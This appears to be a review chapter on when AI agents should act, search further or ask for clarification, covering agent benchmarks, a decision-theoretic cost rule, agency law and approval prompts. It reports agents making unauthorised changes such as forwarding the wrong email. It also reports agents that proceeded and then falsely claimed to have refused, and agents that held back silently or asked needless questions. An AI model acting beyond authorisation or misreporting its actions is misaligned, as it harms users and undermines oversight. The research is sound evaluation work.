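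The tau-bench benchmark (2024) combined a simulated user, tools, rules for the agent to follow and repeated runs of each task. ToolSandbox (2024) added tools that work only when the system is in the right state. Neither benchmark tested much of what agents do instead of acting. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) notes that when a request lacks information, ToolSandbox checks only whether the agent calls a tool. Newer tests also check whether the agent asks a question or declines.

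### When a lucky guess earns full marks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, gives the example of a user who wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email. The thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. An agent that picks one may get credit for finishing the task, even though it could not have known which one the user meant.

Suppose a test has 100 requests like this. In 80 of them, only one email fits, and every agent forwards it correctly. In the other 20, two emails fit, and the researchers have picked one as the hidden target. The table shows the expected results for three invented agents.

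| What the agent does when two emails fit | Tasks completed | Wrong emails sent | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one at random | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks, and gets a useful answer half the time | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| Asks, and never gets a useful answer | 80 | 0 | 20 |

A score based only on completion ranks the guesser level with one careful agent and above the other.

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop, save videos and bookmark places on copies of well-known websites while receiving video of what the user sees. In some tasks, the video shows several objects that the user could mean. The score depends only on the final state of the website, so an agent gets full credit even if it picks the right object by chance or corrects a mistake before the end. This scoring is fairly harmless for a shopping cart, which the user can still change before paying, but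 not for a forwarded email, which nobody can take back.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* instead checks every change the agent makes along the way. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* is the set the user authorised, the unauthorised changes are *W* \ *A*, everything in *W* that isn't in *A*. For an ambiguous request, *A* is empty, so forwarding either email before asking counts as a violation.

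Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were told to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on the 45 ambiguous tasks. Rates for individual models ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The overall rate was 10.6% when the target stood alone and 76.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting.

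Another headline figure from the same test is that 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. This is easy to misread because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them automatically counts as achieving the goal. On the remaining 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

### Five tests and what they vary

Ross and colleagues vary whether a model has the information and tools it needs. The model must choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, saying it can't help, and answering directly. Answering directly is always wrong because every question requires a tool. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes instructions that models could already follow and adds one of four faults: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or altered detail, or ambiguous wording.

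*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests search agents on questions that could refer to more than one thing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it shouldn't. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) runs each task several times to check whether an in-car assistant handles it correctly every time.

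| Test | Size | Models | Main result | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, by Ross and colleagues | 3,652 questions | 11 from 2024 | Best model chose correctly 64% of the time, on a sample of 300 | Not admitting that the tools couldn't help |
| Drift-Bench, by Bao and colleagues | Four faults in two kinds of environment | 7, including GPT-5.2 | Scores fell by about 45% on operating-system and database tasks and 21% on tasks using online services | Taking a risky action without asking |
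| InteractComp, by Deng and colleagues | 210 questions | 17, including GPT-5 | Best model answered 14% correctly | Answering too soon, or settling on the wrong candidate |
| AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues | 263 pairs of tasks | 17, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs | Going ahead without objecting |
| CAR-bench, by Kirmayr and colleagues | 240 tasks, 50 of them ambiguous | 11, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Best model got 46% of the ambiguous tasks right in all three runs | Acting before gathering the necessary information |

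All of these models predate autumn 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current ones do.

### Missing details and ambiguous questions

To create the When2Call questions that need a follow-up, Ross and colleagues removed a detail that the tool required. A missing detail is easier to notice than an ambiguous name. If a tool needs a date and the request doesn't contain one, the tool's description is enough to reveal the problem. But a name like "Sophia Silva" fills the name field, and the model has to check the records to find that it matches two reservations. A model could therefore do well on When2Call and still cancel the wrong flight.

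Zhao and colleagues note that When2Call and InteractComp put the ambiguity in the request, while tau-bench and ToolSandbox keep the search tool's behaviour fixed. None of the four was designed to show how an agent's behaviour changes when a search lists, counts or hides a second record.

In one InteractComp question, the user asks about a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it in the air. The intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a plastic puck, but the description also fits baseball, the more obvious answer. The puck is mentioned only in the simulated user's notes, so the agent has to ask the user for more detail.

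GPT-5 answered 68% of the questions correctly when it received the withheld details, 25% when it had to ask for them, and 14% when it could also search the web. It may have answered from the search results instead of asking, much as Wikipedia passages made models ask less often in Su and Cardie's experiment.

In a sample of 50 questions, Deng and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20% to 40% by making it ask at least eight questions before answering. But asking more often doesn't guarantee better answers. GPT-4o-mini asked 2.4 times as many questions as GPT-5, and its answers improved only about a fifth as much.

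In Drift-Bench, letting models ask questions raised scores by about 10 to 21 percentage points on operating-system and database tasks with ambiguous wording, but lowered scores on tasks that used online services. Bao and colleagues found that some models stopped following the strict format for tool calls after switching to conversation, and others gave up after technical errors. A low score on these online-service tasks may therefore have little to do with misunderstanding the user.

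### Pairs of tasks and repeated runs

Pairing a task where the agent should act with one where it should ask a question prevents an agent from scoring well by never acting, which avoids wrong targets, or by always acting, which avoids needless questions. An agent that acts with probability *p* regardless of the task gets both tasks right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

On average, the models in AgentAbstain passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place, but Gemini passed more of the tasks that called for action (90.5% to Claude's 76.5%) and fewer of the others (65.4% to 79.0%).

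Only one of the eight categories in AgentAbstain covers ambiguous actions. GLM-5 had the highest score in that category, at 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about three points, and small differences between models mean little.

When agents should have held back, they went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they held back without telling the user. In 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused. A judge who read only the final message would pass these runs, so Liu and colleagues also check the log of tool calls. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received that information in a tool result and carried on, like the older agents that ignored a count of two reservations.

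CAR-bench gives an agent 58 tools for things like navigation and climate control. If a driver asks for a route to Paris and there are several, the agent should first check the driver's stored preferences and ask only if they don't show which one to choose. It fails if it guesses wrong or asks a question it could have answered itself. About 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks came from acting too early, which includes asking the driver before looking for the answer itself.

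Kirmayr and colleagues report that, over three runs, GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once and 36% every time. It therefore solved about a third of the tasks every time, a third only sometimes and a third never. Its success rate in a single run was 46%. If every task had been equally hard, a model with that rate would have solved about 84% at least once and only 10% every time, so some tasks are much harder for it than others. The tasks it solves only sometimes are also a problem for users, because a request that worked before may fail when repeated.

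Researchers are still using the benchmark, whose public set has 254 tasks according to *Policy as Code* (2026). That paper and *TRACE* (2026) both describe systems intended to make agents more reliable on it. But training on one test may not carry over to another. A version of the model xLAM-2 fine-tuned on tau-bench did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B on CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, but solved only half as many of the ambiguous ones in a single run.

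### Newer models

The newest Claude and GPT models always stopped when a second match was reported in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but they seem less reliable at noticing what a user has left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who often omit some of their requirements. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

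Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. The rest had nothing to do with any requirement. When the researchers compared runs of the same task with and without a question, four models did better when they asked and five did worse. A model may ask when a run is already going badly, so this doesn't prove that asking was useless.

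In EgoUseBench, GPT-6.1 Terra had the highest success rate of six models, 87.0% over 200 tasks, and also came first on the 28 tasks with several possible referents. Scoring is based only on the final state, so the model's success rate doesn't show how often it resolved the ambiguity and how often it guessed.

### Simulated users

A test can measure how well an agent asks for clarification only if the simulated user responds realistically. In EgoUseBench tasks with several possible referents, the simulated user answers the agent's first question with a prepared reply that identifies the right object, whatever the agent asks. "Sorry?" therefore works as well as a precise question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this setup measures whether an agent asks, but not how well.

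InteractComp's user is much less forthcoming, answering only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent's instructions also forbid it to ask whether a particular candidate is the right one, which rules out the restricted offer, such as "You mean Hornussen?", that people use all the time. The ban stops an agent from working through a list of candidates until one is right, but it also means that a low score partly reflects an unusual kind of conversation. Allowing the user to answer freely raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14% to 26%, still far below the 68% it reached when given the full details.

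A sensible question can also fail because the simulated user doesn't have the answer, as with the customers in the retail test who had no email address to give.

Language models make mistakes when they simulate users, too. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. Deng and colleagues had two people answer 100 of the agents' questions from the same notes as the simulated user. Agreement among all three was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is acceptable but leaves some wrong answers.

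Even a few errors by the simulated user matter when a model has to succeed in every run. Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's failures in five runs of each ambiguous task and found that the simulated user had made a mistake in 7 of the 250 runs. In four of the 50 tasks, these mistakes were the only cause of failure, which lowered the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all five runs by eight percentage points.

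Real people also differ in how willing they are to explain themselves. Bao and colleagues simulated five decision-making styles and found that agents succeeded about 57% of the time with evasive users and more than 67% with logical or impulsive ones. All five simulated users had the original instruction and were supposed to steer the agent towards it. A real user, however, may not realise that there is a second reservation, or may have stopped reading messages.

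### Ambiguity written by researchers

Test designers decide which requests count as ambiguous, which affects the scores. For InteractComp, annotators paired an obscure target with a famous alternative and described only what the two had in common. They rewrote any question that at least two of three models could answer without asking for clarification. Low scores for models that don't ask are therefore partly a result of the test's design. Someone trying to remember the name of a Swiss sport would probably mention the puck, its most distinctive feature, but this method leaves out such details.

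Bao and colleagues describe faults in details as including both missing information and altered values. If an instruction contains a wrong but plausible order number, an agent that follows it exactly fails the task. Nothing in the wording shows the error, so a careful person might make the same mistake.

Some researchers check their tasks by hand. Ross and colleagues estimate that 92% of their machine-written questions are sound. For AgentAbstain, three annotators each reviewed 100 of the pairs and approved between 94% and 98% of them. Researchers can catch badly written tasks this way, but not an unrealistic mix of tasks. Half the tasks in AgentAbstain require the agent to hold back, surely a far larger share than in ordinary office work.

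### Measures that belong together

The mix of ambiguous and clear requests in a test matters most for measuring needless questions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and an agent asks for clarification on all of them and on 5% of the clear ones. It will ask about 60 questions, of which about 50 are needless. The same agent would look excellent on a test in which half the requests are ambiguous, because about 95% of its questions would be necessary.

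Counting questions can't separate the useful ones from the rest. In *AM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 reads the record of each run and marks whether the agent asked for clarification. The vague request "No concrete goal… Please specify" gets the same mark as one that asks which company, output file and format the user wants. *PersonaCUABench* instead sorts questions by whether they concern something the user left out. But a question about something the user has already stated can still be needed. On tasks that required an action, agents asked questions in 78% of cases where the user had wanted to review the action first, mostly to get confirmation.

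Caution can also make an agent less useful. When Ross and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples that included asking and declining, its accuracy on When2Call rose from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy at calling the right tool on another test fell from 58% to 52%. Training a larger model to prefer correct responses over incorrect ones raised its When2Call accuracy from 49% to 70% without this loss.

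A good test should report how often an agent acts on the wrong target, how often it asks for clarification it doesn't need, how many tasks it completes, and how serious its wrong actions are. It should give these figures separately for clear and ambiguous requests, and repeat each task to show whether the agent succeeds consistently.

Severity is the least developed of these measures. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether each unauthorised change is visible outside the organisation, as about half were, but doesn't estimate the harm. Bao and colleagues label some tools as high-risk and count how often agents use them before asking. Kirmayr and colleagues penalise a wrong action in the car even if the agent later corrects it, because an unexpected change could distract the driver. None of these measures would distinguish an agent that sends a harmless newsletter to the wrong customer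 from one that sends that customer somebody else's bank details.

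## Deciding whether to act, look further or ask

An agent that finds two people called Alex can email the likelier one, search for more clues, or ask the user which Alex they mean. Clark and Brennan described the effort involved in asking and in repairing mistakes, but gave no method for weighing one against the other. Paek and Horvitz (2000) proposed one in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, which treats each turn of a conversation as a choice under uncertainty. The system estimates the probability that it has understood, then takes the step with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

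One of Paek and Horvitz's prototypes, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled spoken requests of the kind that front desk staff get at Microsoft's campus. One visitor said, "I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The speech recogniser garbled the second sentence, but the most likely goal was still probable enough for the system to say it would call Smith. Another visitor mentioned a friend on the third floor and asked whether the receptionist could get him. The system wrongly identified a request for directions as the most likely goal. Its probability was about one half, so the system said that it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat the request. Paek and Horvitz illustrated their method with conversations like these but did not report how often it succeeded.

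### When a question is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for agents. Suppose the agent's best candidate is right with probability *p*. Acting on the right target is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one costs *L*. A question costs *c* in the user's time and effort. Assume for now that the question is decisive, so the agent always has the right target once the user answers. On average, the two options are worth:

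- Act now: *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- Ask first: 1 − *c*

Asking is better when 1 − *c* is greater than *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

(1 − *p*)(1 + *L*) > *c*

The left side is the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from a wrong choice, which is the missed success, worth 1, plus the damage *L*. The agent should therefore ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*). The examples in this table are invented.

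| Example of a wrong target | *L* | Ask below this *p* if *c* = 0.1 | Ask below this *p* if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the status of another job | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Emailing another colleague | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Deleting another project's files | 20 | 0.995 | 0.976 |

The burden of asking a question matters a lot when little is at stake, but hardly at all before a deletion. Even a question five times as burdensome lowers the threshold for acting on a deletion only from 0.995 to 0.976.

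If nobody is there to answer, the agent can also wait, which is worth 0 if waiting is harmless. Acting is worse than waiting when *p* is below *L*/(1 + *L*), or about 0.952 for the deletion. An agent that is 97% sure should therefore ask when the user is available and act when they aren't, whereas one that is 90% sure should wait if it can't ask.

Looking further often carries a smaller penalty than asking. Suppose a lookup has penalty *d* and a question has penalty *c*. The lookup has a chance *r* of settling the matter, and the agent asks if it fails. Looking first is better than asking straight away when *d* is less than *rc*. If *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.01, the lookup needs just over a one in ten chance of success. An agent that has to email Alex about the launch should check who was invited to the launch meeting before asking the user which Alex to email.

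The rule also changes if users can correct a mistake afterwards. If the user always notices a wrong choice and correcting it carries a penalty of *k*, asking is better only when (1 − *p*)*k* is greater than *c*. With *k* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.1, the agent should ask only when *p* is below one half. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison by simulating the user's possible answers and corrections. When corrections were easy, it often found that asking gained nothing. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to clarify, which satisfied 44%. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked.

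### A shopping game with a price on questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested models in a game with the same payoffs as the emailing example. The game uses shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an item in the shop, as in "What size is that jacket?" The model reads the dialogue and a list of candidate items, then either names one or asks about an attribute such as brand, price or position. A script that knows the right item answers truthfully. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions. If two jackets are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one and then naming it scores 0.9.

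The researchers first told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer. It asked questions in 52% of the episodes that needed none and failed to ask in 74% of those that needed one. Its average score was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when they told it never to ask. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model's instructions didn't mention identifying an item, and almost any reply that ended in a question mark lowered its score by 0.1. Of its 368 opening questions in a smaller set of episodes, 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as whether to add something to the cart, and only six were about which item the customer meant.

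Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model in four ways:

- Imitation: the model copied an oracle, a program that knows the right item and always asks the question that best divides the remaining candidates.
- GRPO: starting from the imitation model, this form of reinforcement learning plays each episode four times and strengthens whatever the model did in the better attempts.
- ArCHer: this method adds a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each question or answer separately.
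- BACE: the researchers' own method leaves the imitation model unchanged and trains only a chooser, which picks between that model's proposed question and its proposed answer. The chooser also receives a running list of the candidates that remain.

The table gives results for 2,483 test episodes, about two-thirds of which needed no question.

| Method | Right item | Questions per episode | Average score |
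|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told only to respond | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Untrained, never asks | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Untrained, asks if its confidence is below 0.6 | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.646 |
| Untrained, always asks once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Imitation | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

Imitation accounted for nearly all the improvement. GRPO and ArCHer made the model slightly worse, mostly because it gave its answer one question too early in episodes that needed several. GRPO credits every turn of an attempt equally, so a redundant question gets as much credit as a useful one in the same attempt. BACE's lead over imitation was tiny overall and clearest in the 48 hardest episodes, where BACE named the right item after the right number of questions in 27 and the imitation model in 23.

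Through training, BACE learned to ask whenever more than one candidate was left, a policy that a programmer could write in one line. Over 99% of its decisions fit this policy, which matches the ask-or-act rule when the candidates are equally likely.

It could do so because the researchers gave the model a list of every plausible candidate. When a reference was clear, the list held a single item, so the model could tell from the list's length alone whether to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that the decision is harder for a system that has to find the candidates itself, and that real users can be vague or wrong.

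### When the probability is wrong

The model that asked only when its confidence was below 0.6 did not ask in 40% of the ambiguous episodes. Each ambiguous episode had at least two possible items, so the model's confidence should usually have been one half or less. A higher threshold, such as the 0.95 that the payoffs call for, would have caught some of the missed episodes, but not those in which the model was wrongly almost certain. Always asking once worked better, even though it meant asking an unnecessary question about every clear reference.

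An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose an agent reports 99.7% but is right in only 95% of those cases. With *L* at 20, it will delete without asking, and the average result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, compared with 0.9 for asking. Calibration is also hardest to check when the stakes are high. A threshold of 0.995 allows one error in 200, so a developer would need thousands of test cases to find out whether the agent's scores are accurate enough to use.

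More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for clarification less often as reasoning effort increased. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, more effort led gpt-oss-120b to open the second reservation. Both results may be right, since extra reasoning can lead an agent to open a record but can't supply information that only the user has.

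Even a well-calibrated agent shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for every task. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing an illness was worth 10. Their method estimates how much each possible question would improve the expected result and asks only if the improvement is greater than the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across four kinds of task and a range of penalties, it matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, its performance depends on the accuracy of the model's own probability estimates.

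An incomplete candidate set causes a different error. If a search returns one Alex, the agent may treat *p* as 1, although that figure covers only the records it has found. If there is a 1% chance that the search missed the right person, the true probability is 0.99, which is high enough to send an ordinary email but too low to delete an account when *L* is 20. As with Sophia Silva's hidden reservation, the remedy is usually a better search tool. An agent that asks the user to choose between the two people it found should also offer "neither" as an answer, since the search may have missed the right person.

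### Choosing what to ask

When several questions are possible, a common method is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely candidates. If *b* candidates are equally likely and the reply *v* would leave *b*ᵥ of them, the expected gain is:

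log₂ *b* − Σ (*b*ᵥ/*b*) log₂ *b*ᵥ

In an episode from Khebour and Krishnaswamy, a customer asks, "How highly rated is that one?", and "that one" could be any of seven garments. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits.

| Question about | How the replies divide the seven garments | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Available sizes | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.52 bits |
| Brand | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.24 bits |
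| Price | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.13 bits |
| Left or right half of the scene | 4, 3 | 0.99 bits |

The oracle first asks about sizes. The customer replies "M", which leaves two garments with the same brand, price and rating. Asking which side of the shop the garment is on would gain one more bit of information and identify it. But the customer wanted to know the rating, and both garments are rated 2.9, so the extra question would earn points in the game without helping the customer. A real customer also might not know the available sizes.

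Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, that information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not that helps with the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test that avoids this by giving agents planning problems that a program can solve exactly. The program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so the researchers can tell which questions were worth asking. For an agent choosing between customer accounts, the two measures largely agree, because picking the wrong account always matters. They differ when the candidates are interchangeable, such as two identical copies of a file that the user wants to read.

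Information gain can also serve as a training signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch another agent serve simulated customers in tau-bench, and to ask a question when something was unclear. After each question and answer, they measured how much the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal had changed, and used that change as the reward. The reward for staying silent was 0.

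In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking which payment method to use scored 0.65, because the customer's reply contained the card number. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange they had already requested scored −0.05.

At first, the model learned to ask almost nothing but vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, because the simulated customer would respond by revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues then had the simulated customer answer such questions with "No, that's all", which made specific questions more rewarding.

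Averaged over five agents, the trained clarifier raised the share of completed tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model several times its size lowered the share slightly, to 23.0%. The trained clarifier's gain was modest, but there was little room for improvement. One of the five agents completed 15.4% of tasks with vague requests, 17.8% with the clarifier, and only 18.0% when customers explained everything at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than vague requests. In a separate test, success rose as the researchers allowed more questions, up to a point, after which extra questions seemed to distract the agent.

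The clarifier also ran only after a tool call, which was sometimes too late. An airline customer asked for an upgrade for "up to $600" without saying whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that such theories all predict that a question's value depends on its timing. A question about the target of an irreversible action has to come before the action.

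### "Which Alex?" or "Alex Chen?"

When an agent asks whom the user means, it should usually make a restricted offer, such as "Alex Chen from the launch team?", as people do when they can. If it asks "Which Alex?" instead, the user has to work out how to tell the two apart, and a user who knows only one Alex may not see why the agent is asking.

Whether an agent should offer a name depends on how likely the name is to be right. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999), an earlier paper on the Bayesian Receptionist, describes a system that used a series of probability thresholds. The system acted if the likeliest goal was above the highest threshold, asked the user to confirm that goal if the probability was lower, and gathered more information if it was lower still. The burden each question places on the user shows roughly when an agent should offer a name and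 when it should ask an open question. Suppose the burden is 0.05 for a quick "yes" and 0.1 for an open question, and the agent asks the open question only if the user rejects its offer. Offering a name then burdens the user less on average if the name is more than 50% likely to be right. People who reject an offer often supply the right answer at once, which makes offering a little better still.

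A yes-or-no question is risky because the user may approve the wrong name without thinking. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of Alex Chen, and one user in ten carelessly approves a wrong name. The agent will then choose the wrong Alex 1% of the time. With *L* at 20, this adds an average loss of 0.01 × 21 = 0.21, twice the loss from asking an open question. Before a serious action, it is safer to ask a question the user can't answer with "yes", such as "Alex Chen from the launch team, or Alex Kumar from customer success?" This makes the user choose and includes the detail that distinguishes the two people.

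Offering candidates is a mistake when the user has no right to know about them, as when Zhao and colleagues' retail agents named another customer's street. Choosing questions by information gain does not prevent this, because a question that names both streets distinguishes the accounts perfectly. Naming both candidates is fine when they are colleagues in a shared directory.

### Actions that need a check whatever the odds

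Under the cost rule, an agent that is 99.9% sure of its target may delete it without asking even when *L* is 20, because the expected loss is only 0.001 × 21 = 0.021. Zhao and colleagues' standard for a licensed action forbids this if the agent's evidence does not rule out that the user meant something else, however unlikely.

The American law of agency has a similar rule. *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1970) concerned a divorced father who had sold land in instalments. He told the company that handled the payments to send his share of each monthly payment to his former wife, as support for their three children. In 1963 the buyers paid off the balance early, and the company sent her $9,749.31. When the father tried to stop the payments a year later, after learning that the children were in foster care, the money was gone.

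The instructions covered monthly payments and didn't say what to do with a lump sum. The court held that the company should have asked him, and reversed a judgment in the company's favour. It relied on the rule that Zhao and colleagues cite from the Restatement (Second) of Agency. Under that rule, an agent must ordinarily ask when they should notice that an instruction has conflicting readings. An agent who misreads an ambiguous instruction in good faith is protected only if the ambiguity comes from facts the agent had no notice of.

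By this test, an agent that searched for Sophia Silva's reservation had notice of the ambiguity if the results gave a count of two, even if it ignored the count. It had no notice if the search returned one reservation and no sign of another.

Taken literally, the rule would require an agent to ask before almost every action, since nearly any instruction could conceivably mean something else. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces the newer Restatement's more lenient test, which lets an agent rely on a reasonable person's reading of the instruction in context, unless the agent knows that the principal (the person it acts for) means something different. Someone told to email Alex about the launch could reasonably choose the Alex on the launch team. But when Sophia Silva has two reservations, her name alone gives the agent no reasonable basis for choosing one. These rules apply to AI agents only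 by analogy, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons who have both agreed to it.

A strict check is, up to a point, just the cost rule with a very large *L*, but the rule adds up harms and benefits as if they all fell on the same person. Over 10,000 deletions at 99.9% confidence, following it would mean about ten wrong deletions in exchange for avoiding 10,000 questions. Users who are spared the questions might well accept that trade for their own files, but colleagues who lose files gain nothing from it and never agreed to the risk.

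A question can also obtain authorisation, as well as information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) observes that, other benefits aside, an answer has value only if it changes what the agent believes, what it is authorised to do or the value of its options. An airline agent that is certain which flight the customer wants to upgrade may still need the customer's consent to spend the money. In the $600 case, the airline's rules required explicit confirmation before the upgrade, yet Deng and colleagues' reward would count a request for that consent as slightly worse than silence.

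The cost rule is therefore best kept for actions whose consequences fall mainly on the user and are easy to estimate, such as opening a document or drafting an email. A fixed check makes more sense when the action is irreversible and could harm someone else, or when nobody has tested whether the agent's probabilities are accurate. The check can be a lookup instead of a question. If the lookup shows that the user owns only one job, the agent can cancel "my job" without asking.

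## Approval prompts, read-back and correction after the act

An agent that misreads "cancel my job" without noticing has no reason to ask which job the user meant, so weighing whether a question is worth the interruption doesn't help. The user knows and may still catch the mistake, either before the agent acts, if the software shows what is about to happen, or afterwards, while the action can still be reversed.

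### What an approval prompt shows the user

An approval prompt stops the agent before certain kinds of action and asks the user to allow or refuse the tool call. It appears whether or not the agent is in doubt, so it can in principle expose a misunderstanding. But it usually shows the target in the form the software needs. If the command is to cancel job 48213, a user who thinks of the job as "the one that's stuck" has to know its number to spot a mistake. Some commands contain a pattern instead of a list of targets, and the computer turns the pattern into a list of files only when it runs the command.

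Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan describes the work in ordinary language, which is easier to compare with what the user wanted. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most individual commands are probably harmless, so the two rates don't by themselves show that users overlook mistakes.

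An experiment gives better evidence that they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

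This experiment measured attention and did not test wrong targets separately. The planted command was obviously dangerous, so a tester who read it had enough information to refuse it. A prompt to cancel the wrong job contains an ordinary command, which a user can read carefully and still approve. However, the testers weren't protecting their own projects, and people may read more closely when the work at risk is theirs. The decline during sessions may also have occurred partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

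A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A prompt before every command therefore protects less than it appears to. Prompts that appear only before a few serious actions would probably get more attention.

### Read-back in air traffic control

Air traffic control has a stricter routine than clicking "approve". When a controller tells a pilot to climb, turn or change radio frequency, the pilot normally repeats the instruction along with the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens to this read-back and corrects any errors. Failing to correct one is called a hear-back error.

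Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 47 hours of recordings from eight American control centres. Pilots gave a full read-back of 71% of the 3,576 instructions and a partial one of another 12%. They made 27 read-back errors, and controllers missed three. In one, the controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back "two thousand", and the controller went on to give the local air pressure setting. In another, the pilot got two numbers wrong. The controller corrected the one at the end of the message but missed that the pilot had read back a speed of 300 knots instead of 200.

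A smaller follow-up, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017), found nine errors in 1,169 instructions, and controllers missed two of the errors. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites studies with much worse detection. In control towers, 40% of read-back errors went uncorrected, and in approach control, 92% did. The approach control study used a different method, which may explain the gap. What counts as an error is partly a matter of judgement, because pilots often reorder or shorten an instruction and controllers let harmless differences pass.

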